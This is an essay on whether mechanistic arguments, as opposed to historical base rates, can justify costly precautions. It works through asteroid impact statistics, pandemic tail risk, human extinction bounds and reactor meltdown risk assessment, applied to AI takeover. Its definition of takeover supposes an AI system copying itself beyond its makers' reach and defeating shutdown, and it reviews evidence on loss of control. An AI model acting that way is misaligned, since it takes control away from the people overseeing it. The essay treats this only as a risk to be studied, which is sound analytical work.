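# Base rates and mechanistic arguments as grounds for precaution

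## Two grounds for expecting a catastrophe

One ground for expecting a catastrophe is a record of how often similar events have happened. The other is a mechanism, a traceable series of steps that would lead to the event. An insurer who prices cover for car accidents relies on a record, because thousands of comparable drivers have already had accidents. An engineer who warns that the core of a new kind of reactor could melt, though none has, relies on a mechanism. The fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, the pumps that carry the heat away can fail, and fuel that gets hot enough melts.

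Either a base rate or a mechanistic argument can persuade people to spend money on safety. People disagree about how much a mechanistic argument can justify by itself when the measures are expensive and the event has never happened. Nuclear engineers faced that question before the first large reactor accidents. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers describe ways AI systems could take control from people, but nobody can point to a case where this has happened.

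### Terms

A *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind has happened per unit of time or exposure. If 1,000 drivers in a city had 50 accidents last year, the base rate is 5 accidents per 100 drivers per year. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, here the drivers of that city. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use the same example and add that an insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car. Each choice of class gives a somewhat different rate, and there is no rule for deciding which is correct. Predicting next year's accidents from any of these rates also requires assuming that next year's drivers will resemble last year's closely enough, which statisticians call exchangeability.

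A *mechanistic argument* concludes that an event can happen because a known or proposed chain of causes leads to it. For example, an inspector who finds water seeping under a dam that has stood for sixty years may argue that the water will carry soil away and widen the gap until the dam gives way. This argument supports the conclusion that the dam can fail, but estimating the probability of failure, such as 2% a year, takes further evidence.

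A *precaution* is a measure people take against a possible harm before they have a good estimate of its probability. For example, a town may close a cracked bridge before anyone has worked out the chance of collapse.

*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its makers could not reach, defeat every attempt to switch it off, and from then on decide what people could do. Official documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply it to scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, which would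 be a disaster but not a takeover.

### The sceptic's argument and the opposing one

The case against costly precaution on mechanistic grounds has three premises when someone applies it to AI takeover:

- Premise 1: A costly precaution needs a credible probability of the harm.
- Premise 2: A credible probability comes either from a record of similar events or from well-tested theory.
- Premise 3: AI takeover has neither a record nor a well-tested theory.
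- Conclusion: Costly precaution against AI takeover is unwarranted.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of the argument. They base the first premise on political legitimacy, which they take to require that a government give the people it restricts an explanation they could accept. The conclusion does not imply that takeover is improbable, and it does not rule out measures that impose little burden.

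The opposing argument begins with harms that nobody can undo after the first case. No record of such a harm can form in time to be useful, because the count is zero before the first event and there is nothing left to prevent after it. A government that pays for costly precautions only where a record exists will therefore never pay to prevent a harm of this sort, whether its true probability is one in three or one in a billion.

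Sceptics can accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, concede that concrete evidence may come too late. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting useless or harmful measures and waiting may leave society exposed.

History offers some support for acting early, though less than advocates of precaution sometimes suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where people disregarded the danger to the lungs because no causal link had been proven, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. But asbestos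 and tobacco made people sick, and being slow to act on that evidence is a different problem from facing a harm that leaves no record until it is complete. These are also cases where the warning turned out to be right, and a fair test would include warnings that proved wrong. Casper and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks of AI.

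The opposing argument also has a gap. It shows that we cannot always require a record before acting, but not that any particular mechanism is sound. Taken alone, it would justify precautions against any irreversible catastrophe that someone can describe. It also does not refute a sceptic who accepts well-tested theory in place of a record. If astronomers calculated that a large asteroid was on course for Earth, both sides would pay to deflect it, although no asteroid of that size has struck in recorded history. The remaining dispute is whether a partly tested chain of causes can ever justify a costly measure.

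### The range from record to mechanism

Most forecasts of catastrophe rest partly on a record of past events and partly on an account of the mechanism that would cause one. Forecasts of asteroid impacts rest mostly on the record, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Forecasts of pandemics rely somewhat more on mechanism, since many pandemics have happened but air travel, crowded cities and laboratory work have changed the conditions under which the next one would start. Forecasts of reactor meltdowns at first rested mostly on mechanism, but they can now also draw on the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Forecasts of AI takeover rest on mechanism alone, because no takeover has happened, and the theory of how AI systems come to pursue goals is far less settled than the physics of a reactor.

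No estimate of the risk of human extinction can rest on past events alone. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply a rate for them. Even an estimate of extinction by asteroid therefore needs a mechanistic step, from the size of the impact to the death of everyone. Since both cases depend on mechanistic steps, a sceptic about AI takeover has to argue that its steps are weaker than those for asteroids.

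An estimate of the risk of nuclear war shows how the two grounds mix. Martin Hellman, an engineer, produced it in 2008, and Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, take it apart. Hellman multiplied four numbers:

- The yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis: 3 in 50 years, or 0.06.
- The chance that such an event becomes a crisis of that kind: 1 in 3, because one of the three did.
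- The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon: 0.1 to 0.5.
- The chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war: 0.1 to 0.5.

The product runs from 0.0002 to 0.005 a year, or from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200. The first two numbers come from the historical record and together amount to one crisis in fifty years. The other two come from the judgement of people who lived through the Cuban crisis. Some of them had put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used as low as 0.01, but Hellman raised that floor to 0.1 because they had spoken before the West knew of the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons. The factor of 25 between the lowest and highest results comes entirely from the last two numbers. The first two are also weakly supported, since they rest on a single crisis.

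### How researchers have estimated existential risks

Hellman's method is one of many. Rowe and Beard, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed the methods researchers had used to assess threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. These methods fall into three families.

The first ground is extrapolation from records. An analyst counts past events, divides by the time they span, and assumes that the process behind them will continue. That assumption can fail even when the record looks very regular. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart, so seismologists expected the next in 1988, but it came in 2004. A short record can also miss a real risk. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.4% a year has about a 67% chance of not happening in a century (0.996¹⁰⁰), so a century without one is only weak evidence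 that the risk is lower. For this reason, some analysts also count near misses, which requires deciding what qualifies as one.

The second family is modelling, and its main tool is the fault tree, which came from safety engineering. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works backwards through the events that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". A hospital loses all power only if the mains fail *and* the generator fails. If the chances on a given night are 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, the chance of both is 1 in 5,000, provided that the failures are independent. If a flood could stop both, that figure is far too low. Bayesian networks, a more flexible kind of model, can represent such shared causes, but the analyst has to supply many more numbers. Rowe and Beard warn that an analyst may overlook a cause altogether, and that authors do not always make clear where their probabilities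 came from. They describe a fault tree by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum for a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, with six conditions that must all hold. Someone still has to estimate how likely each condition is.

That usually leads to the third family, expert judgement. In its simplest form, one expert gives a best guess or a survey averages many. More structured forms try to correct for bias. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and answer again. Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Prediction markets reward accuracy with money or points, and some projects recruit "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. All of these methods are hard to apply to existential risk because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions,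 and Rowe and Beard estimate that superforecasters are reliable only up to about twelve months ahead.

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest almost entirely on judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found that 45% of 66 sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The survey results that Rowe and Beard collected are also hard to compare. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100. A survey published in 2014 found a mean of 18% for existential catastrophe, but it asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist, and it set no date. A 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers found a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome.

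Experts on method don't agree on how to rank records, models and opinion. Rowe and Beard proposed a ranking that roughly put records above models and models above opinion, and they rated extrapolation "high" for rigour. Two years later, Beard and colleagues grouped extrapolation with simple models and rated the pair "low", slightly below individual opinion. The rating of individual opinion for handling uncertainty fell from "high" to "very low". The two papers used somewhat different criteria, and the later one calls its assessment informal, so the ratings are best read as considered opinion.

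Some published figures were not meant as predictions, and readers who treat them as forecasts will be misled even if the arithmetic is careful. According to Rowe and Beard, Hellman deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take the number seriously, and the economist Nicholas Stern chose a figure for the risk of human extinction to suit a calculation about how much weight to give future generations.

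### Probability, size of loss and quality of evidence

Probability, size of loss and quality of evidence vary independently. We have excellent evidence that a die has a one in six chance of landing on six. If a stranger guesses that a new restaurant has a one in six chance of closing this year, the probability is the same but the evidence is poor. In either case, someone betting on the outcome could stake a drink or a house. Much of the disagreement over AI takeover comes from confusing these three things.

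Some researchers keep them apart explicitly. Beard and colleagues define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and survey only the probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports probability and confidence separately. In 2013 it judged with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" (at least 66% probable) the warmest thirty-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. Rowe and Beard recommend doing the same for existential risks, where an assessor might be far more confident in a probability estimate for asteroids than in one for AI.

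Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The rating was weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, not because they had found the dangerous properties absent. Uuk and colleagues add that a risk with complicated causes can seem less well supported by evidence than an equally dangerous risk with simple causes.

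Weak evidence is no reason to assume a high probability either. Rowe and Beard come close to treating it as a reason for concern when they discuss an estimate that puts the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7% a year. They argue that such a wide range, with such a high upper end, calls for more attention to the risk. This is persuasive where there is support for the 7%, such as a count of past crises and a model of how warning systems fail. A sceptic can reply that nothing comparable supports either end of the range for AI takeover.

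## What records of asteroid impacts and pandemics establish

The records of asteroid impacts and pandemics are among the longest for any type of catastrophe, but neither includes an event that came close to killing everyone.

### Estimating a rate from a record

Suppose a village has flooded 4 times in the last 100 years. Dividing events by exposure gives a rate of 4% a year. The true rate may be different, because luck alone gives some centuries more floods than others. Statisticians often describe this luck with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of exactly k events in n years is

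P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

An analyst can use the formula to find which rates fit the count reasonably well. For 4 floods in 100 years, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 10.2% a year. The interval narrows as the number of events grows, so a record of 400 floods in 10,000 years has the same average but an interval of only 3.6% to 4.4%.

A neighbouring village has had no floods in 100 years. Dividing floods by years gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. With k = 0, the formula becomes e^(−λn), the probability of no events in n years. Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives almost exactly 3/n. By this *rule of three*, if no event has happened in n years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n a year. For this village, the limit is 3% a year.

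The rule gives a limit, not a best guess, because 100 years without an event are too few to tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

Small counts also vary widely from year to year. Astronomers spotted four small asteroids before they hit Earth in 2024, and none in 2025. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to small-number statistics rather than a change in the impact rate. The Poisson model makes this plausible. If astronomers spot two a year on average, a year with none has a 14% chance, and so does a year with four or more.

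### How often asteroids hit Earth

The largest impact in recorded history happened in 1908, when an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). Astronomers estimate the rate of larger impacts mainly by counting the asteroids that could cause them.

Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, explains why. When a large asteroid breaks up in a collision, its fragments have more surface area between them than the original did. They therefore suffer more collisions and break into still smaller pieces. This grinding produces a *power law*:

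N(>D) = C × D^(−b)

Here N(>D) is the number of objects wider than D, C sets the overall number, and b sets how quickly the number falls as size increases. If b were 2, objects ten times as wide would be a hundred times as rare.

In the real curve, b changes with size. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) models the near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Its main fit gives about 6.5 million objects wider than 10 metres, 30,000 wider than 100 metres and 780 wider than 1 kilometre. That makes b about 2.3 over the first tenfold increase in width and 1.6 over the second. Extrapolating from the first increase alone would predict about 140 objects wider than a kilometre, too few by a factor of more than five.

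Astronomers avoid this mistake by measuring the curve at several sizes. For small objects, they use fireballs, the flashes that objects up to about 20 metres wide make when they burn or explode in the atmosphere. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) found that the slope changes with size here too, following a "broken" power law for objects between centimetres and metres wide. For large objects, astronomers use telescopes, which have found nearly all of them.

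Telescopes miss most near-Earth objects of intermediate size, so astronomers correct for what they miss. Nesvorný's group used the Catalina Sky Survey, which detected over 15,000 near-Earth objects from 2013 to 2022. They simulated many objects on each kind of orbit and calculated what fraction the survey would have detected. If it would have detected one in ten of a certain kind and it found 50, there are probably about 500. A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so the group used an infrared satellite's measurements of 428 objects to convert brightness into size.

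Craters provide another check. Earth has more than 170 confirmed impact craters, but water and moving continents have erased most of the others. The Moon and Mars preserve their craters better. According to the US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), small, fresh craters on both are broadly consistent with a dip in the curve at intermediate sizes.

The last step is to go from the number of objects to the number of impacts. The Council cites an average collision probability of about 1.6 in a billion per object per year. With about 940 objects wider than a kilometre, its estimate at the time, that means one impact every 660,000 years or so. The Council's own approximate figures are close to this:

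| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average interval (years) | Scale of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1 | 200 | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 10 | 2,000 | Local |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 | Regional |
| 600 m | 20,000 | 200,000 | Below the threshold for global catastrophe |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 | Possible global catastrophe |
| 5 km | 10 million | 30 million | Above the threshold |
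| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million | Mass extinction |

A more recent calculation shows how much chance can affect such a figure. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million objects bright enough to be about 140 metres wide or more for 150 years, and three hit Earth. That is 4 impacts per billion object-years, or one impact every 11,000 years for an estimated 22,800 real objects. The team gauged the uncertainty by adding or removing one hit, which gives a range from one in 17,000 years to one in 8,000. A 95% Poisson interval for three events is much wider, from about one in 53,000 years to one in 3,800. Four of the seven earlier estimates they list, which go back to 1941, fall inside this interval.

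Those three impacts were simulated. The rate comes from combining a count of real asteroids with the laws of motion, so even this base rate is partly mechanistic, although few mechanisms in science have passed as many tests as those laws.

Telescopes have found almost all near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, about 95% of the total, with about 50 left to find. It lists 11,373 wider than 140 metres, about 45% of the total, with about 14,000 left to find. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the total above 140 metres at roughly 25,000 and the share found at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026).

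The total number of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres is less certain than the published error bars suggest. The Catalina model gives 20,000 ± 2,000, while *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) gives 30,600 ± 800, which would mean that astronomers had found only 36%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one model leaves out a source of error. Data from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should help reduce the uncertainty. It started its ten-year survey in July 2026, according to ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026), and *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids* reports that astronomers expect it to raise the known share of larger near-Earth objects from 40% to 70%.

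### How large an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe

To estimate the rate of global catastrophes from the rate of kilometre-wide impacts, scientists have to work out how large an asteroid must be to harm the whole world, and they have never observed an impact of that size. They propose that falling hot debris would start fires across continents, while dust would darken the sky, cool the climate and, in the worst case, stop photosynthesis. The National Research Council considered the threshold size unknown "beyond very crude estimates" and doubted that a sharp threshold exists, because the effects probably depend on the season and on the kind of surface the asteroid hits.

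Analysts have therefore had to assume a threshold. Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who published the first quantitative assessment in 1994, placed it between 0.5 and 3 kilometres and assumed that any impact above it would kill a quarter of the world's population. A 2003 study used a cautious 1.5 kilometres, although earlier modelling had suggested 2 or 3. The estimated frequency of global catastrophes depends heavily on this choice. On the Council's figures, one would occur every 200,000 years if the threshold were 600 metres, and every 30 million years if it were 5 kilometres.

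Most of the estimated deaths also depend on the threshold size at which an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. Chapman and Morrison's figures came to a few thousand deaths a year, averaged over a very long time, though no direct evidence shows that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of those deaths come from rare, enormous impacts. Surveys may since have cut the estimate to about 100 a year. But Boslough warns that newer simulations of explosions in the air suggest smaller asteroids could cause a global catastrophe, which would cancel part of that reduction.

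Researchers test models of the global damage from asteroid impacts against volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons tests and traces of ancient impacts, but Nugent and colleagues note that little data exists to validate the models. The evidence is still far better than for AI takeover, because the physics of dust and heat is well tested and the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs left a crater.

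### Replacing a rate with a list of orbits

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, so whether a given asteroid will hit Earth this century is largely determined already. A general impact rate is useful only while nobody knows which asteroids are out there. Once astronomers find one and calculate its orbit, they stop treating it as a random object and assess it individually. The National Research Council compares this to looking both ways before crossing the street. Looking doesn't change where the cars are, but a pedestrian who has looked no longer needs to know how many cars use the road on an average day.

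The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example of a risk estimate for an individual object. A telescope in Chile first reported it on 27 December 2024. By 29 January 2025, astronomers had calculated a 1.3% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. This was above the 1% threshold at which an international warning network alerts the United Nations, and the UN notified all its member states. It was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for an alert. Later observations put its width at about 60 metres, enough to cause severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. A group of space agencies considered planning a mission to deflect it but decided it was too early.

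The estimate rose to 2.3% and then to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.004% by 24 February, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

When an asteroid is going to narrowly miss Earth, we should expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day it could hit form a line 100 Earths long, with Earth somewhere on it. If all positions are equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Then the line shortens again, Earth falls outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

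For a year after that, the asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon on the same date. Astronomers eventually put that chance at 4.3%, but observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface and sees no significant risk to Earth for the next century.

The general rate would have been a poor guide to this asteroid. Objects at least 50 metres wide hit Earth about once every 2,000 years, so the chance of an impact in any year is about 0.05%. In mid-February 2025, the evidence about this one object justified an estimate sixty times higher for an impact on a single day, and a week later it justified a much lower estimate.

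The list of orbits leaves out most of the smaller asteroids, and it can't include long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to go round the Sun. The Council put these comets at less than 1% of the original danger. Their share of the remaining danger grows as surveys find more asteroids, and astronomers would have at most a few years' warning of an approaching comet.

### What past epidemics show about future ones

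Epidemiologists cannot list the pathogens that will cause the next pandemics. They have to rely on past epidemics, which happened under conditions that have since changed.

Marco Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a global data set of epidemics from 1600 to the present. To compare outbreaks centuries apart, they measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration, so a slow epidemic can have a low intensity and still kill many people. They estimated separately how intense epidemics are and how many occur each year.

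The intensities, which covered four orders of magnitude, fitted a single curve with a power-law tail. The number of epidemics a year varied ninefold over the four centuries, so the team let the rate change over time. They found that the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920 had ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. At the present rate, one would occur every 400 years on average (95% interval 332 to 489 years), which gives about an 18% chance of one in an 80-year life. They also estimated that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change exposes people to more diseases from animals.

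The interval is very narrow for such a rare event. A single event in 400 years would by itself give a Poisson interval from one in 72 years to one in about 16,000 years. Marani's group got a narrower interval by assuming that the frequencies of moderate and extreme epidemics lie on the same curve, so that the many moderate ones help estimate the rate of extreme ones. If that assumption is wrong, the true uncertainty is much larger.

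The curve falls slowly, with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the few largest events account for much of the total. By contrast, adding the world's tallest person to a crowd of a thousand barely changes the crowd's average height.

Past averages can be very misleading when the tail is this heavy. If epidemic deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 0.71, and the smallest epidemic kills 1 unit of people, half of all epidemics will kill fewer than 2.7 units. The average is about 47 units if no epidemic can kill more than 10,000 units, and about 187 if the ceiling is a million. The average depends on the ceiling and on a handful of huge events, and a short record will probably contain none of those events. With no ceiling, any exponent of 1 or less makes the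 average infinite.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, found a tail of this sort in 72 epidemics from the last 2,500 years, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They adjusted their method to reflect that an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist. They concluded that planners should prepare for extremes and not rely on average death tolls or on forecasts from standard epidemic models. Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses, but the result held when Cirillo and Taleb randomly altered the tolls or dropped some of the events. This check can't account for unrecorded epidemics, which were probably small or far from literate societies.

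A heavy tail is a good reason to distrust averages, but it gives much weaker support for any estimate of the probability of extinction, because the curve does not account for biology. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 30 million of 1.8 billion people over three years, or about 6 in every thousand a year. A disease that killed everyone within a year would be about 170 times as intense. If Marani's curve continued that far, such a disease would appear about once in 15,000 years. But humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long at such a rate is about two in a million. This comparison is rough, because early humans lived in small groups that rarely met and had different epidemics from ours. Still, beyond some intensity, epidemics are very probably rarer than the curve implies, plausibly because some people resist any disease, remote communities escape,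 and a pathogen that kills quickly runs out of people to infect. Those reasons are mechanistic, and no epidemic on record is large enough to show at what intensity the frequency begins to fall below the curve.

### Why the natural record says little about engineered pathogens

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and harm to the host is mostly a side effect. A person who engineers a pathogen could aim for harm directly, combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, and release the result in several cities at once. The frequency of plague and influenza since 1600 therefore does not indicate how often such attacks will happen or how bad they would be.

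The record of engineered pathogens is too short to help much. Scientists first transferred genes between organisms in the early 1970s, and in the roughly 53 years since then no epidemic from any source has killed a tenth of humanity. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5.7% on the yearly chance of such an epidemic, which would allow even odds of one within twelve years. This calculation also overstates how much the record establishes, because it treats all 53 years as equal exposure, when far more laboratories can modify a virus today than could in 1975.

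Analysts can also count laboratory escapes, such as the one in Birmingham in 1978 that led to the last known death from smallpox. But an escape becomes a global catastrophe only after further steps, and analysts have to estimate the probability of each. As with asteroids, a sceptic who wants costly precautions against pandemics but not against AI takeover has to argue that the mechanism behind pandemics is better tested.

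### Choosing the reference class

Even when many events are on record, the base rate depends on which ones an analyst counts. Since 1900, influenza has caused three pandemics that each killed at least a million people, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which is a rate of 2.4% a year. Adding HIV and COVID-19 raises the count to five and the rate to 4%. An analyst could also add the plague pandemic that began in China in the nineteenth century and killed millions in India after 1900, or leave it out because antibiotics now cure plague.

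The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible because a narrower class contains cases more like the one we want to predict, but it also contains fewer of them, which makes the estimate less precise. With three influenza pandemics, the Poisson interval for the annual rate runs from 0.5% to 7%. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when two narrow classes overlap. The next pandemic might be a respiratory disease that comes from a laboratory, which would put it in two classes, neither of which contains the other.

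Choosing a reference class is fairly easy for asteroid impacts, because the impact rate has changed little over the period that matters and objects of the same size do similar damage. It is much harder for pandemics and for accidents in reactors of different designs. For AI takeover, people disagree about whether any suitable class exists.

### Survivorship and the background rate of extinction

A record of extinctions is also defective because no species can record its own, so survivors find a clean record whatever the extinction rate. Whether 500 or 990 of a thousand inhabited planets lose their people to extinction, the people on the remaining planets look back on a history without such an extinction. This *survivorship bias* threatens any attempt to apply the rule of three to our own survival.

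Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) made such an attempt in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they consider a higher rate almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the probability would be 10%, so they consider the true rate likely to be lower. (The rule of three gives a limit between the two, 1 in 67,000.) Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about ten times as old, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000, but whether earlier human species belong in the count is again a question about the reference class.

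Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to change their limits on the natural rate of human extinction by much. One reason to agree is that their figures fit evidence that the bias doesn't affect in the same way. We can observe the extinctions of other mammals and other human species, and the impacts that left craters on the Moon, because none of these events prevented us from existing. They say explicitly that the limits do not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as biological warfare.

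*Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (Manheim, 2018) argues that even the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Changing conditions are a good reason for this doubt. For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that wiped out one group would often have died with it. Today an infected traveller can reach almost any large city within a day or two, and billions of farm animals live packed together where new strains can develop. Vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation, however, reduce the risk. Most of the historical record predates all of these changes, so it cannot be used to determine whether the overall risk has risen or fallen.

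## What models of reactor meltdown established before and after the accidents

Engineers published detailed estimates of the chance of a reactor meltdown before any large commercial reactor had melted. They could do so because a meltdown results from smaller events, most of which had already happened many times, such as pumps failing to start, pipes leaking and operators misreading instruments. Large accidents followed at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so we can check these mechanistic estimates against what happened.

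### From a leak to a damaged core

In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the ways a system can fail, assign a probability to each step, and combine the probabilities. They use fault trees, like the one for the hospital's power supply, together with *event trees*. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next, which shows the possible accidents. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches.

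Suppose a reactor can develop a small leak in its cooling system. The numbers in this example are invented. A *reactor-year* is one reactor operating for one year.

- **The leak:** It happens once in 100 reactor-years.
- **The backup pumps:** Two pumps should replace the lost water. Each fails to start 1 time in 100, so both fail by coincidence 1 time in 10,000. A maintenance mistake disables both together 1 time in 1,000. The chance of having no pump is therefore about 0.0011.
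- **The operators, if the pumps fail:** They try to connect another water supply and fail 1 time in 10.
- **The operators, if the pumps start:** They misread an instrument, conclude that the reactor has too much water and switch the pumps off 1 time in 500.

Either mistake by the operators leads to core damage, meaning the fuel overheats enough to release dangerous amounts of radioactive material inside the reactor. The chance of a leak, failed pumps and no other water is 0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900,000 per reactor-year. The chance of a leak followed by operators switching off working pumps is 0.01 × 0.002, or about 1 in 50,000. Together they come to about 1 in 47,000.

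Nearly all the risk comes from operators switching off working pumps, so a clearer instrument would help far more than a third pump. That would still be true if operators made the mistake only a fifth as often as the analyst assumed. The estimate of total risk is less robust, because an analyst who didn't think of this mistake would report 1 in 900,000, which is too low by a factor of 19, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the omission.

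Analysts estimate the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes largely from records. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) argue that components are roughly exchangeable, so one pump's history helps predict another's. When the NRC compared the failure rates in its models with operating experience, the two generally agreed. Early analysts had to rely on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would begin, and their estimates turned out to be too high.

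Analysts have much less data on human error and on shared causes of failure, such as one mistake that disables both pumps, so they fill the gaps with judgement. A reactor model therefore combines measured rates with educated guesses, and the guesses may determine its estimates for the paths to meltdown that contribute most to the risk.

### Why the early estimates varied so much

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes several attempts by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to estimate the risk of a reactor accident long before anyone had a reliable way to do so. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact figure.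 *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would support the idea that anyone could calculate one.

An update in the mid-1960s produced two more estimates of the chance of a major accident. The first, based on the operating record, was at most one accident in 500 reactor-years. This limit was loose because the record was short. The second combined judgement, failure data and diagrams, and ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

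A dispute over emergency shutdown shows how a calculation can produce such tiny numbers. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. General Electric's figure is plausible only if the safety devices fail almost independently, but a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

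### WASH-1400

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger study, which the AEC's leaders hoped would reassure the public. In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen gave them a rough figure of 1 in a million for a meltdown with serious effects on health. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of any meltdown at 1 in 17,000. The two figures describe different events, but Wellock reports that the draft overturned a widespread belief that any meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The method is somewhat more credible for having produced a number its sponsors had not wanted.

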